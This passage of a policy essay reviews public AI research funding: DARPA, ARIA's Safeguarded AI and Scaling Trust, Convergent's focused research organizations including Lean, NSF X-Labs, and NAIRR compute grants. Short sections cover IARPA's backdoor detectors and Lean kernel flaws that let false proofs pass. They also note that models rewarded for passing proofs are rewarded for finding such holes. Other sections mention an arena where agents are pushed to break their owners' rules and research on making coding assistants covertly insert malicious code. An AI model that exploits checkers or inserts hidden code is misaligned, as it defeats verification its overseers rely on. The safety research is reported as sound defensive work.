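The program had many management problems. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on it. DARPA had seven directors during those years, one of them acting. Kahn and Cooper left within months of each other in 1985, as did Lynn Conway, the executive DARPA had hired to turn their ideas into a working plan. Ronald Ohlander, who managed the AI research, wanted one contractor to take responsibility for fitting the pieces together, but left before developing the idea. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office, reorganized the research into new categories and then spent much of his time fighting budget cuts. His successor, Jack Schwartz, thought nobody could coordinate the development of such a complex technology and withdrew support from lagging areas such as expert systems, which Cooper's applications needed.

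At ARPA-E, projects that changed director did no worse than others. Those projects were separate, so a new director could take over one without understanding the rest. Strategic Computing needed someone to keep a single design coherent for ten years, and an agency that replaces its managers every few years is badly suited to that.

Even so, better management probably wouldn't have saved the plan. Speech recognition succeeded and computer vision failed under the same managers, budgets and turnover. NavLab research on self-driving vehicles continued after DARPA cancelled the Army vehicle, but when Roland and Shiman published their book in 2002, almost two decades of work had not produced a NavLab vehicle that could do what DARPA had promised in 1983. *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on the book, similarly suggests that it was too early for many of the plan's goals.

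The new computers were a scientific disappointment that management made worse. Most AI programs of the time reasoned step by step, so engineers couldn't easily divide the work among thousands of processors. Stephen Squires, who ran the computer design program, responded by dropping the goal of machine intelligence and pursuing speed alone. In 1993 congressional auditors criticized DARPA for overemphasizing hardware and for not buying new machines from rivals of its two favored suppliers.

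Roland and Shiman contrast Strategic Computing with the Apollo spacecraft. Apollo's managers could plan the connections between millions of parts because the parts already existed or were within reach, while Strategic Computing's managers were trying to connect parts that nobody had invented. A consolidated AGI project could face the same problem, unless scaling up today's models turns out to be enough to reach AGI, in which case Apollo is the better comparison.

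### PAL and the origins of Siri

DARPA returned to the idea of an integrated AI system in 2003 with PAL, the Personalized Assistant that Learns. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, led its largest project, CALO. About two dozen universities and companies worked with SRI on software that would manage a busy person's email, meetings and documents and improve with use. In 2007 SRI set up a company called Siri to turn part of this work into a consumer product. Apple bought the company in 2010 and built Siri into the iPhone the following year.

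PAL is probably the clearest case of a DARPA AI program reaching a mass market, though it is hard to say how much credit it deserves. Siri's founders drew on the project's people and ideas, but they built much of the product afterwards with private money, and another company, Nuance, supplied the speech recognition. PAL's designers also chose a goal that allowed for more errors than Cooper's. An office assistant is useful even if it handles only half of its tasks well, but a fighter pilot would soon switch off an assistant that was wrong half the time.

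### DARPA and IARPA today

In 2018 DARPA announced AI Next, a commitment to spend more than $2 billion over several years on new and existing AI programs. By March 2024, about 70 percent of the agency's programs used AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form, according to a DARPA official quoted by the U.S. Department of Defense (2024). Because AI is spread across so many programs, it is almost impossible to say how much DARPA now spends on it or to judge the results as a whole.

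Two recent DARPA programs have returned to applications from the 1980s in narrower forms. In the Air Combat Evolution program, AI software flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot in 2023, with safety pilots on board. The RACER program funds software that drives military vehicles across rough country fast enough to keep up with human-driven vehicles, and leaves the vehicles and sensors to others. AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles* reports that officials were already discussing civilian uses about halfway through the program. Off-road driving is a sensible choice for DARPA because commercial self-driving companies have concentrated on roads.

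The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the ARPA-style agency for US intelligence, started a program called TrojAI in 2019. Its teams build detectors for backdoors, which attackers plant in a model to make it misbehave when it receives a particular input. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested the detectors on batches of models, some with backdoors and some without. An agency can therefore set a measurable goal for AI safety research, although a detector that catches the testers' backdoors might miss one that a skilled attacker designed to escape it.

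All of these programs work on uses or weaknesses of AI, and none funds the training of a frontier model. Apart from the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize contest, few have much to do with the systems that the leading companies sell. A British program is the best recent example of an ARPA-style program that tried to work at the frontier.

### ARIA's original plan for Safeguarded AI

The United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) opened in 2023 with a design close to DARPA's. One of its first programs, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, came from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who became its program director. Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that testing an AI system gives too little assurance. Tests can reveal dangerous behavior, but a system that passes them may still misbehave on inputs the testers didn't try. He wanted mathematical proofs that the risk of harm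 in a given setting stayed below a stated limit.

The program had three technical areas. Teams in the first would write the mathematical language and software for describing real systems and checking proofs about them. Teams in the second would adapt frontier models to help build the descriptions, find the proofs and train AI systems that could pass the checks. Teams in the third would test the results on problems such as balancing electricity grids or planning clinical trials.

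Dalrymple also had a political aim. He thought rival AI developers might agree to use the most powerful systems only with such guarantees, if this approach could make the world safe from rogue AI in less than 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the economic value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

ARIA spread the first area's funding widely. It expected to make 10 to 16 awards for theory, worth up to £3.5 million in the first year, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024). The software teams were to get a further £14.2 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's listing for them. The machine-learning work was to go to a single organization, which would get £18 million, almost a third of the whole budget. Dalrymple wanted the first area's work to be public, but he wanted the machine-learning work done in a secure environment because he thought it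 could make AI easier to misuse.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) called for proposals from UK-based non-profits with first-rate cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. Applicants also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. In effect, ARIA was planning a very small consolidated project inside a distributed program.

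### The award ARIA never made

Applications were due on October 1, 2025. Close to the deadline, Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the new organization was supposed to develop would soon "come online" without it. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on November 28, the agency's chief technology officer then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

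ARIA later dropped a planned second round of awards for applications such as energy and logistics, but let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, took over as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million to the first area, the mathematical tools. She also set aside the political aim for the time being because an international agreement had become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient by helping people check the enormous amount of software that AI systems write.

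Its first target is cybersecurity, where ARIA is building on a successful DARPA program called HACMS. HACMS teams used mathematical proofs to show that critical pieces of software would behave as intended. The software then withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The proofs took a lot of expert labor, and Ammann is betting that AI can greatly reduce that labor.

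By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed the machine-learning award as cancelled and invited proposals for provably secure software on a rolling basis. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group attacks what they build. The program is due to end in late 2027, so most of its results are still to come. ARIA has showcased one applications project, in which the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply-chain workers and made mathematical models of their processes. HASH is now working with industrial partners to build and test its tools.

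### What the cancellation gained and lost

About 21 months after publishing its thesis, ARIA abandoned the largest single award in the program, apparently in a few conversations. It is hard to imagine a big public project with staff, buildings and a congressional sponsor doing the same. ARIA could do so partly because its rules were flexible, and partly because it had split the award into two phases and hadn't yet signed the large contract, so stopping cost it little. Stopping cost the applicants more. ARIA had paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, but other applicants had to prepare up to 50 pages and find outside funders at their own expense.

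The program needed to change course because private companies had overtaken it. Trouble was predictable under Azoulay and colleagues' conditions for using the ARPA model, since investors were already eager to fund better frontier models. An £18 million budget over two years could not have competed with private investment. The mathematical tools are a better use of ARIA's money because they become more useful as the companies' models improve. Dalrymple expects the companies to want them for training, too, since a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than an ordinary software test.

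Being overtaken was arguably good for taxpayers, because the government expected to get the capability without paying for it. But ARIA had also wanted a new kind of institution, a secure non-profit that would decide carefully what to release, and better commercial models don't replace that. Under the 2025 timetable, the new organization would also have taken over maintenance of the program's software in late 2027. Since the cancellation, Ammann lists the question of who will maintain it as unresolved.

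The decision also rested on a forecast. Ammann cites an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific program that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The experiment supports Dalrymple's general view of AI progress, but it is weaker evidence that commercial models will learn to prove things about a power grid, a skill few customers are asking for.

### Scaling Trust

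ARIA's newer AI program seems designed with this kind of surprise in mind. *Scaling Trust* (2026), its February call for proposals, offers part of a £49.8 million budget for tools that let AI agents deal safely with other agents they have no reason to trust. For instance, an agent might negotiate a purchase for its owner without revealing the most the owner would pay.

ARIA's program has three tracks. The first funds basic research by three research centers and 4 to 12 smaller teams. The second pays 4 to 6 teams to build open-source agents and components. In the third, the Arena, anyone's agents can compete for a share of an initial £8 million in prizes. ARIA scores the agents on whether they complete their tasks and follow their owners' security rules while other contestants try to make them break those rules.

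ARIA plans to run one trial season, then decide whether to continue or redesign the program. After that, it can add or retire challenges every quarter, because it expects the technology to keep changing quickly. The call scheduled the live Arena to open in the last quarter of 2026, so even if it opens on time, there would be little to judge by the end of that year.

Companies that sell AI agents have strong reasons to make them secure, so ARIA could be overtaken again. ARIA has a better case for funding neutral tools and tests that work across rival companies' products, because no single company has much reason to build them for the others. If the companies agree on common standards themselves, the quarterly reviews should at least let ARIA find out before it has spent most of the money.

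## What can a focused research organization do that a university or company cannot?

Scientists in many fields lack shared tools like the ones ARIA wants for AI agents, because the people who could build them have little reason to. A focused research organization (FRO) exists to build one such tool and then close. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the model in 2020 in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group in Washington. According to FAS's *Emerging Technology*, the plan was for the federal government to start 16 FROs in four years for about $1 billion, at $25 million to $75 million each. Federal money was slow to come. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that starts and supervises FROs, and raised most of the funding from philanthropists.

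### Why nobody else builds the tool

One of Convergent's FROs, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, is trying to make it 100 times cheaper to measure the proteins in a single cell. The project needs a professional engineering team to work on one system for years, which a university group would struggle to provide because academic careers depend on individual papers. A company could hire the team, but its investors would want it to sell the method or keep it secret. A permanent institute might have the money and goodwill, but it can't easily assemble a new team around a problem that scientists have only just noticed.

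In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2025) look for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff can finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. In *Get involved*, Convergent Research tells would-be founders to use an existing institution if one can do the job without badly distorting it.

Marblestone and colleagues guess, from conversations with scientists, that perhaps only 100 to 200 problems currently pass that test. Solving all of them would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion.

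### From bottleneck to handover

Convergent's staff start by asking scientists what their field is missing. Researchers rarely have a worked-out answer, since it makes no sense to spend weeks planning a project that nobody will fund. Convergent therefore runs workshops, pays fellows and makes open calls that offer funding. It favors tools that many later inventions could depend on, as much of modern biology depends on cheap DNA sequencing.

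The founders then hire a team. Convergent had worried that good scientists would not give up academic freedom or company shares for a job that lasts about five years, but it says recruitment has gone well, except for some senior technical positions for which big technology companies pay far more. That is a serious problem for anyone planning an FRO in AI.

Convergent originally copied its milestones from DARPA contracts, with numerical targets for each stage. Marblestone and colleagues found that teams could not forecast the right targets years ahead, so they now fix the final aim, revise near-term goals several times a year, and set a few points at which the team must justify continuing. This is sensible, but a team that helps rewrite its own targets will rarely miss them. Convergent is supposed to hold teams to their targets by sitting on each FRO's board and dealing with its funders. But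 because Convergent also chose the project and raised the money, it has more reason to be lenient than an ARPA-E program director with nine other teams to fund.

Convergent urges founders to plan from the start how their organization will end. The tool it builds can go to a permanent foundation, a government body or a company. Rodriques treats the five-year limit as a guideline and would accept three or seven years if that suits the mission.

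### What the first FROs have built

Convergent had launched about ten FROs by late 2025. Marblestone and colleagues report these results for some of them:

| FRO | Aim | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Squared Technology Institute | Make single-cell protein measurement 100 times cheaper and more accurate | Can analyze 27 times as many samples at once |
| E11 Bio | Cut the cost of mapping brain wiring a hundredfold | New methods for tracing neural circuits |
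| EvE Bio | Map how approved drugs act on human receptors | Largest public dataset of its kind |
| [C]Worthy | Measure how much carbon ocean projects remove | Public software and atlases |
| Forest Neurotech | Image and stimulate the brain with ultrasound | First human brain-activity images from an ultrasound chip |
| Cultivarium | Let scientists grow and engineer any microbe | Software that predicts growth recipes from a genome |

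These are real products, and a university group would have found several of them hard to make. But the figures come from the organization that runs the projects, and they mostly describe what teams have made, not how many other scientists use it. Some of the wording is also generous. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone says the protein project has improved "cost-performance" 27 times, but analyzing 27 samples at once would make each one 27 times cheaper only if every other cost fell in proportion.

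Marblestone and colleagues set a much higher standard for success, a "scaled revolution" across a whole field. Lean is the only one of their projects clearly close to meeting it.

### Lean, the proof checker

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A mathematician using Lean first writes the claim in code, for example that for every number *n* there is a prime larger than *n*, and then writes the proof. In this case, some prime divides (1 × 2 × … × *n*) + 1. If that prime were no larger than *n*, it would also divide the product, and so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. Lean breaks the proof into tiny logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Mathematicians can build on Mathlib, a shared library of more than a million lines of checked mathematics.

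The kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, and AI companies have taken advantage of this. A model can attempt thousands of proofs and learn from the ones that pass, without a human marking them. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, and a system from the start-up Harmonic reached gold-medal standard a year later. According to the Lean project's website, in September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and OpenAI announced Lean-verified results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

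For several years, only de Moura and a student, Sebastian Ullrich, added to Lean's code, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). As more mathematicians came to rely on Lean, they expected a finished product, but the two founders were still writing research papers. The founders opened the Lean FRO under Convergent in July 2023. Its staff have since built a new compiler, better documentation and tools that fill in routine steps of a proof. "Without this money, it would be impossible to run," de Moura told the foundation, one of the funders.

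The FRO deserves only part of the credit for Lean's success. De Moura began Lean while working at Microsoft, so a company did start this public good, though it didn't turn Lean into a product. By the Lean FRO's own chronology, work on the current version began in 2018, and volunteers finished moving Mathlib to it in the month the FRO opened. AlphaProof's medal came only a year later. The FRO can more plausibly take credit for keeping Lean working as the number of users and the amount of AI-written mathematics have grown enormously.

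### Can an AI cheat the checker?

In July 2026 the Lean team fixed two flaws in the kernel within a week. A malicious program could exploit either one to make the kernel accept any statement as proved, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean FRO's recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs still protected against that flaw.

The second flaw also defeated that procedure, according to Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* (2026). Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, had used AI to help write a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The team fixed the flaw an hour after the bug report but three days after Kumar published the disproof, according to the team's account, quoted in skybrian's forum post *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker,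 nanoda, did not have the same flaw, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's flaw and a different one in nanoda.

Dalrymple's argument that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than an ordinary software test probably still holds, since both holes were obscure and the team closed them quickly. But developers who reward a model for proofs that pass also reward it for finding such holes. The Lean FRO is adding a command that rechecks a proof with several independent kernels. In September it released another checker and a proof in Lean that the checker is consistent.

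A kernel cannot check whether the claim in code matches the claim in the announcement, so someone has to read it. The FRO has opened a public registry, Palomar, that publishes the exact statement behind each verified result. Palomar is a good example of what an FRO is for, because few companies would have much reason to run a neutral registry of their rivals' claims.

### Who pays for Lean now

The FRO's first backers were philanthropists, including Simons Foundation International, which gave $5 million. In 2025 Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave $10 million, half to the FRO and half to a new initiative for Mathlib at Renaissance Philanthropy. Companies that use Lean have since donated too. Harmonic gave $300,000 in early 2026. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* describes Amazon's donation that July as the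 largest in the FRO's history. The amount isn't public, but it must exceed Gerko's $5 million.

The FRO's mission was to make Lean self-sustaining within five years, so support from its users is a good sign. The plan is to turn the FRO into a permanent foundation, like the one the makers of Linux set up. On the original timetable, that would happen in mid-2028. The company money creates a possible conflict of interest, because de Moura is both an Amazon employee and the FRO's chief architect. Amazon's Byron Cook says the company wants Lean to stay outside Amazon because customers and regulators find it easier to trust a proof when they can inspect the tools. That gives Amazon a commercial reason to leave the FRO alone, at least while its interests match the mathematicians'.

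### NSF's X-Labs

Governments have begun to copy the model. In August 2025, Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 federally funded "X-Labs", according to the American Institute of Physics. These independent teams would each receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, or $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion for all 25. That December, the National Science Foundation announced a smaller program, Tech Labs, of up to $1 billion. By May 2026 it had renamed the program X-Labs and raised the figure to $1.5 billion, which it plans to invest over the next decade.

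Under NSF's original call for proposals, a team first gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months to plan its work and set up an independent organization. NSF then decides which teams get two or three years of full funding, at up to $50 million a year, with a possible further phase. NSF pays only when a team completes an agreed milestone. Teams must be able to hire, spend and change direction without a parent institution's approval, and to make decisions "in days not weeks". $1.5 billion would pay for between 5 and 25 teams if each ran for six years at full scale.

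X-Labs differ somewhat from FROs because NSF wants them to produce commercially viable platforms that are ready for private investors, and results beyond papers and datasets. EvE Bio's drug dataset, one of Convergent's clearest successes, might not qualify. Rodriques had urged NSF to support work far from any market or entirely open source, because that would differ most from what companies already do.

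The rules also exclude technologies with substantial private investment and projects that are mainly data centers, so an X-Lab can't be a small frontier AI company. The topic closest to AI is "Super Intelligence for Physical Systems", which NSF announced in September 2026 under the name "Artificial Intelligence for Physical Systems". The other topics are scientific instruments, quantum systems, computing hardware and biological sequences.

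*NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* (R&D World) reported in July that officials had not yet written the criteria for choosing the fully funded teams or settled the intellectual property terms. As of December 3, 2026, NSF's website listed five topics but named no winners. The planning phase was due to start that month.

### The British version

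ARIA's cancelled award for Safeguarded AI showed a weakness of the ARPA model. A program manager can only fund organizations that exist or that someone is willing to create. ARIA is trying a different approach in its partnership with Convergent Research. Convergent's *Announcing our new collaboration with ARIA as an Activation Partner* (2025) describes the aim as helping the agency "create a performer".

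Convergent reviewed nearly 100 applications and chose five founding teams for a six-month residency. One of the ideas was hardware for AI governance, which could, for example, let regulators verify how people use AI chips. ARIA and Convergent had promised at least one new FRO, and in April 2026 they launched two, Meridial and Echo Labs. BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026) puts ARIA's total contribution to the two at £21 million. That is probably less than Convergent's usual minimum of $20 million per FRO, so they may need other funders.

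### Would it work for AI?

None of this shows that FROs achieve more than the same money would have achieved elsewhere. There is no comparison group of similar university projects with similar budgets, and the reports of good results come largely from people who run or fund the organizations. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment, or really many experiments". Supporters can reply that no comparison is possible because FROs take on projects no other institution would attempt. This is partly right, but it makes failure hard to recognize. NSF could get a better comparison by tracking the planning-phase teams that narrowly miss full funding.

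Philanthropists also chose the first FROs, often through personal introductions, and a government may choose worse. It might spread the money across regions or favor safe applicants. Marblestone doesn't think careful selection has to produce timid projects, because outside experts reviewed all of Convergent's FROs. He suggests giving a program manager real authority over the choice, as ARPA agencies do. Rodriques thinks open federal competitions could work better than personal introductions, since teams would know in advance what money was available. Some scientists also worry about NSF's ordinary funding for basic science. Inna Vishik, a physicist, told The Scientist that she hoped the new program would not "cannibalize" it.

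Speed is a bigger problem in AI. The Lean FRO opened nearly two years after Convergent first approached its founders. X-Labs will probably begin full-scale work in autumn 2027 at the earliest, also nearly two years after NSF announced the program. The five years start only then, and ARIA's plan for a new machine-learning organization went out of date in less than two years.

Lean has coped by planning over shorter periods. In 2026 its team switched from yearly to six-month roadmaps and decided not to build a debugger because AI agents were getting so good at finding bugs. Lean and ARIA's mathematical tools both gain from better AI models, whereas a team that spent five years building a better theorem-proving model would have had to stay ahead of Google and OpenAI. FROs for tests, datasets, security tools and checking software look like much safer bets than FROs for AI capabilities, though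 their founders still have to guess what AI companies won't build. An X-Lab that starts full-scale work in 2027 may not deliver its first platform until 2030.

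## What do public compute grants buy?

A public compute grant gives scientists time on computers that their own institution can't afford. They keep their current jobs, whereas scientists who join a focused research organization (FRO) leave theirs for about five years.

AI researchers mostly need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run models. According to Bruch (2024), *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities*, the San Diego Supercomputer Center got $5.3 million for an expansion that included 34 servers with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each, which works out to about $39,000 per GPU. At that price, a $500,000 research grant would buy about a dozen GPUs, with nothing left for salaries. Meta planned to buy more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

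### How a researcher gets machine time

The main American program of compute grants for AI research is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF leads. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply. A researcher at an eligible organization in the United States can submit a proposal at any time. It must be under three pages and include a goal, a calculation of the machine time needed and evidence that the team is ready to start. At least two reviewers score each proposal in roughly monthly rounds. A committee then matches the successful proposals to particular machines and may cut the amount of time requested. Applicants hear within three months, and successful ones get an account one to three weeks later. They have 12 months to use their time, can request an extension through the program's help desk, and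 must publish what they produce.

Reviewers assess whether the method is feasible and whether the team needs the machines, and applicants can cite an earlier peer review as evidence of scientific merit. Compute grants therefore tend to follow other funders' decisions. Antypas (2025), in *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, reports that NAIRR's researchers had funding from 11 federal agencies, foundations and non-profits.

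Dahan and colleagues also warn applicants that they should show experience at a similar scale, which is hard for people who have never had access to such machines. NAIRR addresses this with start-up grants of up to three months on one system, with a decision within two weeks.

Every organization that supplies resources, including some AI companies, has people on the matching committee. An applicant who wants only publicly funded machines can ask to be hidden from the companies. Anyone planning to look for flaws in a company's model has good reason to ask.

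### From pilot to operations center

In 2020, Congress ordered a study of a national AI research resource. The resulting task force delivered its final report in January 2023 and asked for about $2.6 billion over six years. That October, President Biden told NSF to start a pilot within 90 days, and the pilot opened in January 2024. Bates's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes it as a mix of existing public supercomputers and donations from companies and non-profits.

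According to Antypas, NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects by April 2025. That acceptance rate is high for a federal program and suggests that NAIRR rations machine time more by reducing the size of requests than by rejecting them. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across every state. By September 2026, NSF counted more than 800 research projects.

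The pilot's term ran to January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September 2026 NSF announced a permanent operations center, which the San Diego center will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Its staff will build a single national portal, support users and coordinate the organizations that supply machines. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The award pays for this work rather than for machines, so NAIRR's computing capacity still depends on other budgets and on donors.

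Congress had not yet authorized a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the center, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. A bipartisan bill, the CREATE AI Act, would write the program into law. The version introduced in March 2025 would also let the program accept private donations, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*.

### Hubs that must bring their own computers

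In summer 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program for up to ten state and regional "AI Infrastructure Hubs". NSF contributes $4 million to $12 million to each hub over five years for coordination, technical staff and training. Each hub is a consortium that has to raise all the money for its computers, data and software from states, universities, companies and philanthropists (*U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs*, 2026).

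Such a consortium might build something like a project in Utah. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) describes a five-year, $50 million partnership between the state, its main university, a family foundation and two companies for a machine with 264 H200 GPUs, a version of the H100 with more memory. Ten hubs on that scale would have 2,640 GPUs and cost their backers $500 million, five times NSF's contribution.

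The design makes federal money go further, but it favors places that already have money. NSF says access to AI infrastructure is "highly uneven" across the country, and a state without a rich university or donors like the Huntsman family may struggle to form a consortium. NSF does offer planning grants and asks each hub to serve small and community colleges. The first deadline was November 4, 2026, and the next is a year later.

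### A NAIRR grant and a frontier training run

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ training operations per second, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ per hour. The 2023 reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations is therefore about 28 million H100-hours. Real chips run well below full speed, but this reduces the output of public machines by the same proportion, so the comparison still works.

NAIRR awards vary a lot in size. Bates reports that David Baker's protein-design group at the University of Washington got 5,000 hours on Lonestar, a machine in Texas. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center reports that 30 NAIRR projects had time on its Bridges-2 machine in June 2025. That machine's 80 H100s can supply about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, or about 23,000 per project if the 30 projects split them equally and nobody else used them.

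The federally supported machines that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 H100-class GPUs. Running nonstop for a year, these GPUs would supply about 12 million GPU-hours, and older chips might add a third to that. But NAIRR can allocate far less than the total, because scientists in other fields use the same machines.

Companies have added some large gifts. The cloud company Voltage Park promised the most GPU-hours, a million on H100s, according to NSF.

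The Energy Department makes much bigger awards through its own competitions. INCITE (2026) gave a team led from the Sorbonne 1.3 million node-hours on the Aurora supercomputer to build AI models for drug discovery. Each Aurora node has six Intel GPUs, so the award comes to 7.8 million GPU-hours.

| Compute | Approximate GPU-hours | Compared with a 10²⁶ FLOP training run |
|---|---|---|
| Baker's NAIRR award on Lonestar | 5,000, on older GPUs | Less than 1/5,000 |
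| Equal share of the H100s on Bridges-2 for a year | 23,000 | 1/1,200 |
| Voltage Park's entire gift | 1 million | 1/28 |
| INCITE award on Aurora | 7.8 million, on Intel GPUs | About a quarter |
| All 1,360 H100-class GPUs on NAIRR's list for a year | 12 million | About two-fifths |
| One training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 28 million | 1 |

These figures understate the gap between public and private compute, because leading companies have almost certainly gone well past 10²⁶ FLOP since 2023. They also overstate what NAIRR has awarded. CSET calculated that the machine time the pilot allocated in its first months came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3 percent of 10²⁶. In theory, that was enough to train GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. Nearly 90 percent of the pilot's initial capacity was in one supercomputer, Summit, which the Energy Department planned to retire that October.

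The INCITE award shows that the US government already owns enough hardware to train a large model, but it mostly uses that hardware for physics, chemistry and climate research. Under the *ALCC Allocation Request Cap*, DOE rejects without review any request for more than 25 percent of a machine's available hours. CSET adds that the unusual designs of such supercomputers make it harder to train large AI models than their raw computing power would suggest.

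### What fits inside 23,000 GPU-hours

A typical grant of 23,000 GPU-hours over a year is enough to keep between two and three H100s running continuously. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, and two H100s have 160 gigabytes of memory. The grant can therefore keep an open model of that size running all year while researchers test it or record what happens inside it. CSET estimates that training Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in 2023, would take the whole pilot about two days, or around 240,000 H100-hours, which is about ten times the grant.

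A team could train smaller models with 23,000 GPU-hours. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), and a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight. A model with 3 billion weights then needs 6 × 3 billion × 60 billion, or about 10²¹ operations. If the GPUs run at a third of full speed, those hours are enough for about 25 such models. With that many, the team could seriously compare a new architecture with the transformer at that size. The comparison can't show whether any advantage would hold at a thousand times the compute, which a company would want to know before changing its design. Chessen and Martell's portfolio of alternatives to the transformer would need at least some much larger grants.

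NAIRR's projects mostly fit these limits. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code while appearing to work normally. A Cornell team built a simulated environment in which models try to tie and untie knots, and found that they did worse as the knots got more complex. At the University of Utah, one group is studying how to detect misalignment in language models, and another is studying how compression affects a model's accuracy and robustness.

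Public compute grants suit interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but only when the model's weights are available. No amount of public compute gives researchers the weights of a closed frontier model. Even with available weights, just loading a model with a trillion of them would take about 25 H100s, far more than most groups could get. The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University gets around this by running large models with available weights on shared machines and letting many researchers examine and alter their internal computations remotely. OpenAI has offered NAIRR users up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social impact, which let them send questions to its models but not examine their internal computations.

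### Britain and the European Union

Britain has bought more AI computing for its researchers than the United States has, relative to its size. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, has 5,448 H100-class GPUs, four times as many as NAIRR's whole list. It could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about seven months if nobody else used it. Isambard-AI and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, form the core of the UK's AI Research Resource, which the government said in July 2025 it would expand twentyfold by 2030. The US total is much larger if it includes the Energy Department's machines, but AI researchers have to compete with every other science for those.

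The European Union had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These support centers are attached to public supercomputers and serve start-ups and small companies as well as academics. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each could do a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 12 days, so they would be the first public compute program close to the frontier. However, private investors are supposed to provide most of the money and will presumably want to sell much of the capacity, so a gigafactory might not give university teams in its country any more free computing time.

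### Does access change who does research?

NSF says NAIRR let many teams do work that would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible". This is true in at least some cases. Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, uses NAIRR to teach undergraduates machine learning.

NSF's counts of projects, states and students measure how widely it has shared the machines, but they are little help in judging what recipients would have done without them. Many already had federal grants, and some would have found time on another system or picked a smaller model. Baker, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, would presumably have managed without his 5,000 hours. After a year in which the pilot approved 350 projects, Antypas listed both near-term and long-term assessment among the things a full NAIRR would need.

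Tracking near-misses would help here, as it would for ARPA agencies and X-Labs. NSF could also compare teams whose requests the matching committee reduced with teams that got everything they asked for. Such a study would need the sort of data that the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) already publishes on how it scales down GPU requests in its yearly competition and on the monetary value of its awards.

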